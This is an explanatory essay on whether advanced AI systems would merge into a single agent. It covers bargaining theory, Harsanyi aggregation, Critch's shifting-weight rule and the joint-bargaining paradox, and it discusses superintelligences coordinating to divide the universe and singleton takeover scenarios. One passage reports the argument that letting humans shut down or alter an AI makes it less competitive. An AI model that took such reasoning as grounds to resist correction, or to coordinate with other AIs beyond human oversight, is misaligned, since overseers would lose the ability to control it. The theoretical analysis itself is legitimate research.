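# Why AI systems might refuse to merge: holdout, private information and bargaining power

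## What merging means and why AI systems are expected to do it

AI systems merge when two or more of them replace themselves with a single system, or adopt a shared objective, and commit their resources to it. The idea comes from a debate about what would happen if several very capable AI systems with different goals coexisted. Some writers expect such systems to merge because separate agents spend effort guarding against each other, haggling and sometimes fighting, which a single agent would avoid. But the systems might still fail to agree on a merger. Economists and scholars of war have studied for decades why parties fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all, and much of the theory about AI mergers draws on their work.

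A single dominant AI could also come about without anyone's consent. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on how many superintelligences to expect, model this outcome as the result of an attack. In their simplest version, the first system prevails if it can prepare an attack in less time than its rival's lag in development plus the time the rival needs to set up a defence. This model involves no bargaining, whereas a merger is voluntary and happens only if every party prefers it to what that party could get otherwise.

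### Trading and merging

The computer engineer Wei Dai made an early case for merging in *trade or merge?*, a short message he sent to a mailing list in July 2008. He considered two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay to bargain and to enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on what economists call agency costs, which are losses that arise because the people who run a firm have aims of their own. These costs continue for as long as the merged company exists.

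Two AIs, Dai thought, face the same choice with one of the expenses struck out. By merging he meant something like this: the two AIs build a third, which tries to maximise a weighted average of their goals, and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Suppose U_A and U_B are the parents' utility functions (a utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent wants more). The new AI then maximises

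w · U_A + (1 − w) · U_B

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of A's goals. It has no career or private interests to pursue at the owners' expense, so the agency costs do not recur. The parents need to check only once, while they are building it, that it will pursue the agreed mixture. Dai considered this much easier than verifying what source code an already existing AI is running.

Merging replaces a yearly loss with a one-off loss. If two AIs lost 1 per cent of their output every year by dealing with each other as separate agents, and building and checking a joint successor took 10 per cent of one year's output, the merger would break even after ten years and be a net gain from then on. For agents that plan over centuries, almost any one-off loss is worth accepting. Dai concluded that any society of AIs may merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals,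 which would maximise a weighted average of everyone's original goals.

That one check is important because an AI that has handed over its assets and shut down cannot respond to a flaw it missed, whereas a trader who discovers a fraud can stop trading.

Dai also considered minds that cannot build a joint successor but can modify themselves. A group of them could all adopt the same combined utility function, which should work as well as merging if someone can verify and enforce the change. He suggested that a trusted third party do this, and noted that the process might then stop short of a singleton, because once only two blocs remain, there is no third party left.

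He later wrote in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs will likely coordinate far more easily than humans do, for example by combining their utility functions. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that powerful AIs would keep the peace among themselves through laws that would also protect human property. Dai replied that AIs that can merge do not need law among themselves. He also pointed out that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it seemingly could not merge with one that does not, so this safety measure might make it less competitive.

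### The value handshake

The same idea has a more popular name, the "values handshake". In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), some superintelligences in distant star systems perform a handshake in which both adopt the average of their two sets of values. His essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), published half in jest on April Fools' Day, explains the term with an example in which humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy have built one that wants thumbtacks, and the two AIs compromise.

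If a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI fought, each would risk losing everything, and both would have to divert resources from paperclips and thumbtacks to weapons. Even the winner might be left weak enough for a third party to destroy, and a desperate loser might do something catastrophic out of spite. Two superintelligences could probably both predict the likely winner, which would make fighting unnecessary. If both know that the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each might instead rewrite itself as the same agreed successor, which pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

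Alexander gives two reasons for AIs to merge rather than simply divide the territory. A merged AI presents a united front to outsiders, and it can put every resource to its best use without any trading. An example with invented figures illustrates the second reason. Suppose that the disputed territory holds 100 tonnes each of two ores. A tonne of the first ore yields 3 crates of paperclips or 1 crate of thumbtacks, and a tonne of the second yields 1 crate of paperclips or 3 of thumbtacks. If the AIs split both ores 60–40 and never deal with each other again, the paperclip AI makes 240 crates and the thumbtack AI makes 160. A merged AI with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would turn all of the first ore into paperclips and all of the second into thumbtacks, making 300 crates of each, which serves both parents' goals better. Two separate AIs could get the same result by swapping ore, but they would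 then face Dai's trading costs again.

The handshake can also make a promise binding. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton describes two artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems at least roughly as capable as humans across all domains) that sign a treaty and then build a successor whose goal is to follow it. Neither can break the treaty later, because the successor now holds the resources.

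### A bargain with numbers

Alexander's proposal assumes that both sides do better by agreeing than by fighting. The standard argument for this comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why states with rational leaders ever go to war when both sides know beforehand that war will bring losses. His model is simple enough to work through by hand.

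A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A on average, and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. These values are their outside options, meaning what each gets without an agreement. A will accept any share of at least 0.5, and B any share of at least 0.3. Since B receives whatever A does not, any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is at least as good for both as war.

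| Outcome | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, on average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A's share is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A's share is 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| A's share is 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| A's share is 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

The interval from 0.5 to 0.7 is the bargaining range. Its width, 0.2, is the sum of the two costs of war, and it equals the surplus the parties gain between them by agreeing. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs of war are c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Both parties prefer any division strictly inside the range to war, and at either end one of them is indifferent. The range has some width whatever the odds, as long as at least one party's cost of war is above zero.

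An outcome is efficient if no other feasible outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. War is inefficient, and even the winner could have done better. If A fights and wins, A ends up with 0.9 and B with −0.1. Both would have preferred that B hand over the whole prize, which leaves A with 1 and B with 0. Powell (2006) calls the question of why states sometimes fight anyway the inefficiency puzzle of war. The last row of the table is also efficient because it wastes nothing, but B would rather fight than accept 0.2, so an efficient deal is not always acceptable to both sides.

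Fearon's result needs three assumptions. First, both sides must know that there is some true probability that A would win, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, the prize must be divisible. Third, neither side can prefer to gamble, so each must like getting half the prize for sure at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon found this last assumption plausible for heads of state, with Hitler as a possible exception. It is harder to take for granted in an AI, whose attitude to risk depends on how it acquired its goals.

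Suppose both parties value a share x of the prize at x², so half the prize is worth only a quarter as much to them as the whole. War is still worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, but A now needs a share of about 0.71 to match that and B about 0.55. These add up to more than the whole prize, so no division can satisfy both. A lottery would make a deal possible. If A takes everything with probability 0.6 and B takes everything otherwise, each side gets the same chance of winning as in a war and avoids the 0.1 loss from fighting. But Clifton observes that the loser of the lottery has no reason to give up the prize without a fight unless something binds it.

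Applying the model to mergers takes two adjustments. First, a "share" now means how much of the achievable value the merged agent delivers to one party's goals, and converting that share into a weight is a separate problem. Second, the outside option need not be war. If A and B could live side by side in wary rivalry, with 0.55 for A and 0.35 for B after the cost of watching each other, they would compare a merger with that rivalry rather than with a war neither intends to start. The bargaining range for A's share would shrink to between 0.55 and 0.65 and the surplus to 0.1, so AIs gain less from merging the better they can get along separately.

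Fearon's result also doesn't specify the form of the agreement. It shows that some peaceful bargain is better than fighting, and an ordinary treaty would satisfy this. The claim that the bargain should be a merger comes from Dai's comparison of costs, and someone could accept one argument and reject the other.

### The claim that rational agents never fight

The strongest form of this expectation appeared in a 2017 discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. One participant had argued that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war, because each could fake the source code it showed the other as proof of its intentions. Another disagreed, arguing that war wastes resources and happens only when two agents hold different beliefs about how it would end, so at least one of them holds a belief that is wrong and harmful to itself. On this view, sufficiently rational agents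 would agree on the likely outcome, divide the resources in that proportion and skip the war. In the participant's example, A would take 0.6 of the resources and B 0.4, and each would be 0.1 better off than if they had fought.

The defender of this view argued that even a benevolent superintelligence and one that cares only about paperclips would merge immediately if both reasoned correctly. They would not need an arms race first, because the merger terms could account for the losses they would expect from one. If they could not agree on the odds of winning a war, they could fight over 1 per cent of the universe, or simulate the war, and commit in advance to accept the result. To merge, they would negotiate a design for a joint AI, build it at a site both could monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and shut themselves down.

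Part of this claim is true by definition. The defender held that a way of reasoning that predictably leaves an agent worse off does not deserve to be called rational, and that sufficiently rational agents should be able to bind themselves. Under that definition, a failed bargain could not be evidence against the claim, because it would only show that the agents were not rational enough. The substantive question is whether actual AI systems, however clever, would have the abilities that this definition assumes.

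The most useful reply in the thread came from a participant who drew on Fearon's work. Fearon showed that a bargain both sides prefer to fighting will exist, then asked why rational parties might fail to reach it. He found two explanations convincing. A party may have private information about its strength or resolve and gain by misrepresenting it, or the parties may be unable to commit to a deal that one of them would later want to break. He thought a third explanation, a prize that cannot be divided, was logically sound but seldom the real cause. The participant thought superintelligence might bring the power to commit, but was not sure, and was less willing to dismiss the information problem. Where war is a real possibility, an agent can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength. Agreeing beforehand to exchange information may not help, because a gap in knowledge serious enough to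 make agents fight could also make them refuse the exchange.

The participant called this a hunch and had no model to back it. The defender conceded that bargaining between AIs is a very hard problem, that almost nothing is known about it, and that it would probably involve many kinds of deception. But the defender still held that both AIs have an interest in solving it and would manage to. They still disagree about whether a shared interest in a solution is enough to produce one. Fearon, who was trying to explain historical wars, asked how a shared interest can fail to be enough.

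The same participant also questioned Fearon's treatment of each state as one actor. In practice, the part of a state that chooses war may get the benefits while others bear the costs, and it is not obvious that a superintelligence would be any more unified. Fearon's framework also applies to the governments behind the AI systems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses it to argue that states face a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

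### What the expectation takes for granted

The prediction that rational AIs will merge depends on five conditions besides the existence of a bargaining range. Each is easiest to see in the example of A and B.

- Each side knows how strong the other is. If A put its chance of winning at 0.9 while B still put it at 0.6, A would demand at least 0.8 and B would concede at most 0.7.
- Each side knows what the other wants. A merged agent pursues a mixture of goals, and a party that misdescribes its own goals may be able to tilt the mixture in its favour.
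- The terms hold after the signing, including at a moment when one party could do better by breaking them.
- The parties share a rule for choosing one division out of the many that beat war. If A insists on 0.68 and B refuses to let A have more than 0.55, both positions lie inside the range and there is still no deal. Alexander's rule, shares in proportion to the chance of victory, picks 0.6. That also happens to split the surplus equally, but only because the two costs of war are equal here. If war cost A nothing and B 0.2, an equal split of the surplus would give A 0.7.
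- Nobody does better by staying out. With two parties this follows from the bargaining range. With three or more it does not, since an agent that remains separate while the others merge may enjoy the benefits of their peace without giving anything up for it.

Clifton argues that, a few implausible cases aside, damaging conflict between rational agents results from private information, an inability to commit, or a failure to coordinate. AIs may be better able than states to overcome the first two problems, because they could copy themselves and let a rival inspect the copies. But early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can design transparent successors, and an AI that stopped to build one might fall behind in a race. Coordination failures are harder to prevent, because agents will sometimes have to settle on their demands before they know the other side's.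 Even if both sides are honest and can make reliable promises, their demands may be incompatible.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In several recent forecasts, very few AI systems end up with power over the future, though only some of these forecasts involve an agreement between systems. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) writes in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that most discussion of advanced AI has assumed a singleton. He cites *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which, by his account, the leading American system either takes over alone or merges with its Chinese rival and splits the world with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that about ten AI minds might come to decide almost everything, which would concentrate power without a merger. Dai linked to his argument about easy coordination again in November 2025, in a list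 of problems he had tried to make others see.

Millidge himself expects multiple AIs to persist, though he calls confident prediction foolhardy. He thinks that no AI is likely to pull far enough ahead to defeat all the rest, and that the weaker ones will band together against whichever leads, as players do in strategy games, until blocs of roughly equal strength hold each other in check. In a footnote he allows that the AIs might leave this stalemate by agreeing to share the universe according to their relative power on Earth. This is Alexander's handshake without the joint successor. Millidge leaves the question of whether the AIs would manage it to a later post.

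## Agreeing on what the merged agent should pursue

Two AIs that would both gain from merging still have to choose a goal for their successor. Dai's first proposal was a weighted average of the parents' utility functions. Less than two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described two pairs of AIs that would turn down such a successor. No choice of weights would satisfy them, because they object to the averaging itself.

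### Two targets of 60 per cent

In the first example, one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other AI has the same goal for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if, for example, a war ruins them or each converts half the universe. Both therefore gain from an agreement that ensures one of them succeeds.

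A hypothetical example shows why the weighted average does not provide one. Suppose a successor devoted to paperclips would reach its target with probability 0.95, and one devoted to staples with probability 0.97. If the AIs stay apart, each has a 0.3 chance of reaching its own target. A successor that gives paperclips weight w compares 0.95 × w with 0.97 × (1 − w) and pursues only the goal with the larger value.

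| Arrangement | Paperclip AI's chance | Staple AI's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Staying apart | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Successor with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Successor with weights 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Fair coin decides the successor's goal | 0.475 | 0.485 |

With equal weights the successor makes only staples, so the paperclip AI refuses. If the AIs raise w to 0.51, the successor makes only paperclips, so the staple AI refuses. A fair coin toss would suit both, but a successor that maximises expected utility has no reason to make one, because it values the toss at the average of the two outcomes, which is never higher than the better one. Dai thought that the AI with the less likely goal should accept only if the merger gave it close to a 50 per cent chance. But it needs only a better chance than it would have alone, which here means more than 30 per cent.

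A milder version of the problem arises with ordinary goals. If two AIs want as much as possible of the same resource and value each additional tonne equally, a successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives the first AI all of it. A weight of 0.6 therefore does not mean a 60 per cent share. The weighted sum worked in the earlier two-ore example because a compromise scored higher than making only one product. In Dai's example a compromise is worthless, since a universe that is half paperclips and half staples satisfies neither AI.

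### The safe with two combinations

Dai's second example concerns beliefs. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock and read on a plaque that they may try to open it the next day for $1 per attempt. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because they started from different priors (the probabilities an agent holds before it sees any evidence).

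If they stay apart, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own combination, which is more than the 2 its dollar is worth, so both try. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each combination a probability of about 0.45 and expects 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from a single attempt, so it keeps its money. Trying both combinations would not help, because it would use up two dollars worth 4 for an expected 2.7. Both parents foresee that the successor will leave the safe shut, so they refuse to merge.

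Each parent judges the merger by its own beliefs, even though an outsider might think the successor wiser than its parents, since at least one of them must be wrong.

Logarithmic pooling is another way to combine beliefs. It raises each member's probabilities to a power that reflects its weight, multiplies them together and rescales the result. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and measure its welfare with a logarithmic score. They prove that logarithmic pooling can make every member of a group strictly better off if there are at least three possible outcomes, whereas ordinary averaging never can.

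But it would not open Dai's safe. Suppose the lock has 1,001 combinations and each AI spreads its remaining 10 per cent evenly over the 1,000 it does not favour. With equal weights, the pooled agent gives each favoured combination a probability of about 8 per cent and thinks it about 84 per cent likely that both are wrong.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The weighted sum comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. As d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, recount, he presented it in 1955, developed it in a 1977 book and made it one of his main arguments for utilitarian ethics. He had in mind a moral observer who ranks outcomes on behalf of a society, and a merged AI has the same task on behalf of its parents. The theorem has three premises:

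- Each member maximises expected utility.
- The group, taken as a single agent, also maximises expected utility.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too. (A lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each.)

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. With two members, each lottery can be labelled with a pair of numbers, the expected utility it gives to each member. By the third premise, two lotteries with the same pair have the same value for the group, so the group's value depends only on the pair. The members and the group all maximise expected utility, so each of them values a fair coin toss between two lotteries halfway between the values of the two. The group's value must therefore change at a constant rate along every straight line between pairs,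 which is true only of a weighted sum plus a constant. If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, no weight is negative.

*Total utilitarianism is fine* distinguishes this result from the weaker one that maximising some weighted sum can realise any efficient outcome. The weaker result does not require a group to maximise a weighted sum. According to the essay, the indifference premise creates that requirement, and it also makes the group inherit its members' attitudes to risk along with their goals. A slight relaxation of the premise makes little difference. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proved that if a group nearly satisfies such unanimity conditions, its utility function is close to a weighted sum, with a gap of at most half the violation he allows.

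The paperclip and staple AIs are hard to reconcile with the second premise. They want a successor that prefers a fair coin toss between paperclips and staples to a certainty of either. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of expected utility rules this out through independence, one of its four axioms. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers one prize to another must also prefer a ticket with some chance of the first prize to the same ticket with the second prize in its place. If paperclips are at least as good as staples, then replacing staples with paperclips in the coin toss gives an outcome at least as good, and that outcome is paperclips for certain. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the other three axioms as relatively uncontroversial and independence as the source of most of the theory's structure.

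Harsanyi's use of lotteries implies that the group's members agree on the probability of every outcome, but the two AIs in the safe example do not.

### Drawing the weights by lot

One repair keeps the weighted sum and leaves the choice of weights to chance. In the first example it would go as follows:

1. The AIs agree on a probability q that the successor will pursue paperclips. With the numbers above, any q between about 0.32 and 0.69 leaves both better off than staying apart, so they have an ordinary bargaining range.
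2. They move their assets to a site that both control and from which neither can withdraw alone.
3. They generate a random number that neither can predict or influence.
4. If the number falls below q, they build a successor that cares only about paperclips, and otherwise one that cares only about staples. Then they shut down.

If compromises between the goals exist, the AIs could hold a lottery between two less extreme sets of weights. Clifton worries that the loser of a lottery will not honor the result, but here the loser hands over its assets before it learns that it has lost.

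If the draw selects paperclips, the successor wants only paperclips and has no reason to draw again, since a second toss could only leave it with fewer. If the parents had instead skipped the draw and built an agent that preferred a fair toss to either result, that agent would want to toss again after the coin came up paperclips, and it would pay a small fee to do so every time. The "money pump" argument for the independence axiom is directed at such agents. The agent could avoid paying repeatedly by treating its first toss as binding, but then its choices would depend on a past draw as well as on what it could still achieve.

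*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, treats the same problem mathematically. It plots every pair of expected utilities that two parties could get from a jointly owned machine. Because the machine may choose at random between policies at the start, the efficient pairs form an edge made of straight segments. Maximizing a weighted sum of the two utilities can select a corner of this edge, but if the weights make a whole segment optimal, the machine is indifferent between all the points on it. In the first example the whole edge is one segment, running from 0.95 for the paperclip AI to 0.97 for the staple AI, and every fair bargain lies between its ends.

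Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the edge curves and each point on it has its own weights. This should work where small compromises have some value. It would do little for the paperclip and staple AIs, whose goals are all or nothing, so they would still need the draw.

### Weights that follow the better predictor

A coin does not solve the problem of the safe, because there the AIs disagree about facts. Critch proposes letting the weights change as the facts come in. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), which he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, illustrates this with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will give the cake to one of them or split it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

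If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, because Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Both prefer this second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour. A robot that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights cannot carry it out. If the weight on Alice is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake, and if the weight is outside that range, it always favours the same person. At exactly one third or two thirds, it is indifferent between splitting the cake and favouring one of them, but neither choice gives both people an expected 27.

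Critch proved a general rule for two parties, A and B, and it extends to larger groups. A policy is efficient, judged by each party's beliefs at the outset, exactly when at each step it maximises

w · P_A · E_A + (1 − w) · P_B · E_B

Here E_A is the utility A would expect from an action under A's own beliefs, and P_A is the probability that A's beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed so far. E_B and P_B are the same quantities for B. Each party's influence therefore grows or shrinks according to how well it predicted events. When the parties hold the same beliefs, P_A always equals P_B, so the weights stay constant and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

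In the cake example with equal starting weights, a red cake moves Alice's weight to 0.9 and Bob's to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 20. If Alice had been only 60 per cent sure the cake would be red and Bob 60 per cent sure it would be green, the weights would have moved to 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice the whole cake would then have scored 18, so the robot would have split it. Under this rule, the robot makes only the bets that both parties want.

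With equal starting weights, a successor following the same rule opens the safe. It judges each combination by the beliefs of the parent that favours it, tries both, and devotes the contents to the goals of whichever parent was right. Each parent expects 2.7 from the safe, the same as if it had stayed apart.

Small disagreements add up under this rule. Suppose A thinks an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening each day, B thinks it has a 40 per cent chance, and it happens on 12 of the next 20 days. If A's and B's goals started with equal weights, A's now have a weight of about 0.84. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, implemented a simple agent of this kind and observed it settling bets in a small test environment.

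If the paperclip and staple AIs disagreed about a cake's colour as strongly as Alice and Bob do, they could let the colour decide the successor's goal instead of tossing a coin. Each would then expect a success rate of about 0.86 or 0.87, compared with less than 0.5 from a fair toss.

These gains exist only while the question is open. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* illustrates the general point with insurance. A householder and an insurer can both improve their prospects by agreeing on a policy before lightning strikes the house, but not after. Likewise, two AIs that waited until someone opened the safe would have nothing left to bet on.

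### What such a successor would be like

Critch showed that an agent following his rule acts like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that believes a weighted coin was tossed before the world began. If the coin landed one way, the world works as A thinks it does and A's goals are the right ones to pursue. If it landed the other way, B is right about both. The agent never sees the coin, so it infers from events how it landed. Desai and colleagues describe its estimate as a belief about which utility function is "correct". Critch adds that if human minds work in roughly this way, a shift in this estimate might feel from the inside like finding the answer to a moral question.

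Such an agent would not want to discard its shifting weights. When it sees a red cake, it concludes that it probably lives in the world where only Alice's enjoyment counts, and it gives her the cake without regret. An agent that kept an independent commitment to equal weights would want to drop the bet, because splitting the cake yields 40 in total and giving it to Alice yields 30.

Bob, who lost the bet, would now rather have half a cake than none. Critch and Russell's proposal requires the owners to remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have paid out. Those owners are people, companies or states that continue to exist alongside the machine, whereas AIs that shut down after merging leave no disappointed owner. On this point a merger is safer than joint ownership. The risk that a parent backs out is greatest if the parents transfer their assets slowly, because a parent that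 sees the early bets going against it can stop halfway.

### What remains of the objection

Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be able to agree only on an "irrational" successor, and that AI designers need a broader idea of rationality. The repairs weaken this conclusion because the successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser both after a draw and with shifting weights, though in the second case it reasons about a coin that nobody tossed. Both examples show the failure of one method, which fixes the weights in advance and averages the beliefs. AIs that can run a trustworthy draw or write a contingent goal need not use it.

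The safe also depends on an unusual kind of disagreement. If the AIs disagreed only because they had seen different evidence, they could share it and would then agree. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still do not want to revise their own. He considers this unrealistic when one party has evidence the other lacks, and suggests that a party might then give up some of its weight in return for information.

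Merging itself has other difficulties. Critch notes that his rule does not account for what each party could get by walking away, so a machine that serves only one of them can satisfy it. The rule also works only if both parties report their goals and beliefs honestly. Even an honest party may struggle to write its goals down. Critch calls specifying a utility function to a machine notoriously difficult and expects that machines would have to learn such functions instead. An AI with no explicit record of its own goals would have the same trouble instructing a successor.

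## Giving up a separate bargaining position

Critch's rule identifies the efficient successors but does not settle which one to use, so the parties have to bargain over that choice. What each party gets depends on which offers it can refuse and how well it would do alone, and merging changes both. Two agents that merge may together get less from everyone else than they would have got separately. An agent that lets a rival grow in return for promised benefits may be too weak to collect them when they are due.

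### Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox

Economists often predict the outcome of a bargain with the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). A party's gain from an agreement is how much better off it would be than with its outside option. The solution is the agreement for which the product of the parties' gains is largest. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions: no other agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off, parties in identical positions are treated identically, the units in which each party measures utility don't affect the outcome, and removing agreements that the rule would not have selected doesn't affect it either.

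If two agents can share a prize of 1 by agreeing and get nothing otherwise, the product of their shares is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for an equal split and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for a 60–40 split. With three equal agents who must all consent, the product is largest when each gets 1/3.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 merge before the talks begin. The merged agent and agent 3 are then two equal bargainers, so the Nash solution gives each of them 1/2. Agents 1 and 2 get 1/4 each, down from 1/3, and agent 3 gains a sixth of the prize. Harsanyi, whose theorem produced the weighted sum, described this effect in 1977, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox. The paradox does not depend on Nash's formula. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, use a different formula that divides the prize among blocs and then within each bloc, and they get the same shares.

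The loss is larger when more agents take part. Ten equal agents get 0.1 each if they bargain separately. If five of them merge, their bloc is one of six bargainers and gets 1/6, which is 0.033 for each member. If nine merge, the bloc and the remaining agent split the prize in half, so each member gets 0.056 and the remaining agent gets 0.5. If all ten merge at once, each gets 0.1. The paradox is therefore a problem for mergers that happen in stages, and AIs that different developers finish at different times would probably merge in stages if they merged at all.

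Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga repeat an explanation by the economists Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues. Members of a group who each had a "right to talk" share a single right when the group bargains as one, which benefits outsiders. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, gives this phrase a precise meaning. In his model, each bloc first agrees on a proposal, then a random draw selects one bloc's proposal for everyone else to accept or reject. If all blocs have the same chance in the draw, a member's chance of being the proposer shrinks as its bloc grows. He changed the draw so that a bloc's chance is proportional to its size, which gives every individual the same chance as it had before joining a bloc.

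The same correction works in Nash's formula. According to *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009), the economist Ehud Kalai dropped the condition that the parties be treated equally and found that each remaining solution multiplies their gains after raising them to fixed powers, which act as bargaining weights. If the merged pair has twice the weight of agent 3, the formula maximises y² × z, where y is the pair's share and z is agent 3's. The maximum is at y = 2/3 and z = 1/3, so each member of the pair gets 1/3 and loses nothing by merging. Kalai also showed that a game with unequal weights is equivalent to one with equal weights and more players. Here, the pair bargains as if it were still two agents.

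Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, characterise a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to c^α, where c is the number of members and α is a constant of zero or more. When α is 0, a group counts as one bargainer and the paradox appears in full. When α is 0.5, the pair has a weight of about 1.41 and gets 0.59 of the prize, or 0.29 for each member, which is still less than the third each would get by bargaining separately. When α is 1, the weights are 2 to 1 and the loss disappears. When α is above 1, the members gain by merging.

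*Group bargaining*, by Sethi and Yoo, studies two groups that must each ratify a deal by an internal vote, as countries do with treaties. In their model, a group's total share rises with the proportion of its members who must approve the deal and does not depend on the group's size. A fully merged AI would have no members left to hold a vote, so it would lose this source of bargaining power too.

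### When a bloc gains by merging

The paradox requires that nobody can get anything without everyone's consent. If two votes out of three can decide how to divide the prize, each agent can expect 1/3 of it before any merger, because all three are in the same position. Once agents 1 and 2 merge, they have a permanent majority and can take everything.

| Arrangement | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
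| Three separate bargainers | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agents 1 and 2 merge and count as one | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Agents 1 and 2 merge with weights of 2 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agents 1 and 2 merge under majority rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

A party can lose relative voting power by absorbing another party. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) gives an example with eight parties and 19 votes, in which a motion needs 13 votes to pass. The largest party has 7 votes and a Banzhaf index of 0.485. This index measures how often a party's votes are decisive compared with everyone else's. If the largest party absorbs a party with one vote, its index falls to 0.478, because the remaining small parties are now decisive relatively more often.

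In cases between unanimity and majority rule, a pair can achieve something without the third agent. Chae and Heidhues show in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* that forming a coalition does not benefit its members when only full agreement yields a gain, but can benefit them in other situations. Vidal-Puga gives an example from the economists Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis. Agents 1 and 2 can each produce 1 alone, agent 3 can produce about 2.69 alone, and all three together can produce about 5.19. If agents 1 and 2 can produce 2.5 together, they expect 1.22 each by bargaining separately and 1.25 each by bargaining as one.

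If private information prevents agents 1 and 2 from cooperating fully, they can produce only 2 as a pair, no more than they would make apart. An agreement with agent 3 then adds 0.5. If the pair and agent 3 split this gain equally, the pair gets 2.25, or 1.125 each, slightly less than the 1.135 that each would get separately. If the pair instead gets two thirds of the gain, in proportion to its size, each member gets 1.167 and the paradox disappears. Vidal-Puga (2012) proved that weighting by size removes the paradox in all convex games, where an agent adds more to a coalition the larger the coalition already is.

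For AIs, the most important question is how much they could take by force. Suppose again that the prize is 1, that the merged pair would beat agent 3 with probability 2/3, and that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Without a deal, the pair expects 0.567 and agent 3 expects 0.233. A deal saves 0.2, and dividing the saving equally gives the pair 0.667, or 1/3 for each member. The pair loses nothing by having only one seat at the table, because the seat affects only how the saving is divided. If merging made the pair more effective and raised its chance of winning to 3/4, each member would get 0.375.

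The paradox is more serious when an outsider controls something that others cannot take by force, such as a secret needed to run a facility or a defence too strong to overcome. A bloc that needs the outsider's consent for everything it wants is close to the pure case, in which one seat is worth half the prize.

Blocs could also avoid the problem by merging less completely. Imai argues in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* that the paradox depends on forcing a coalition to act as one player. He and Watanabe had shown earlier that if members sign a binding contract to share their earnings but still bargain individually, the coalition does not change the result, provided that each member values money in proportion to its amount.

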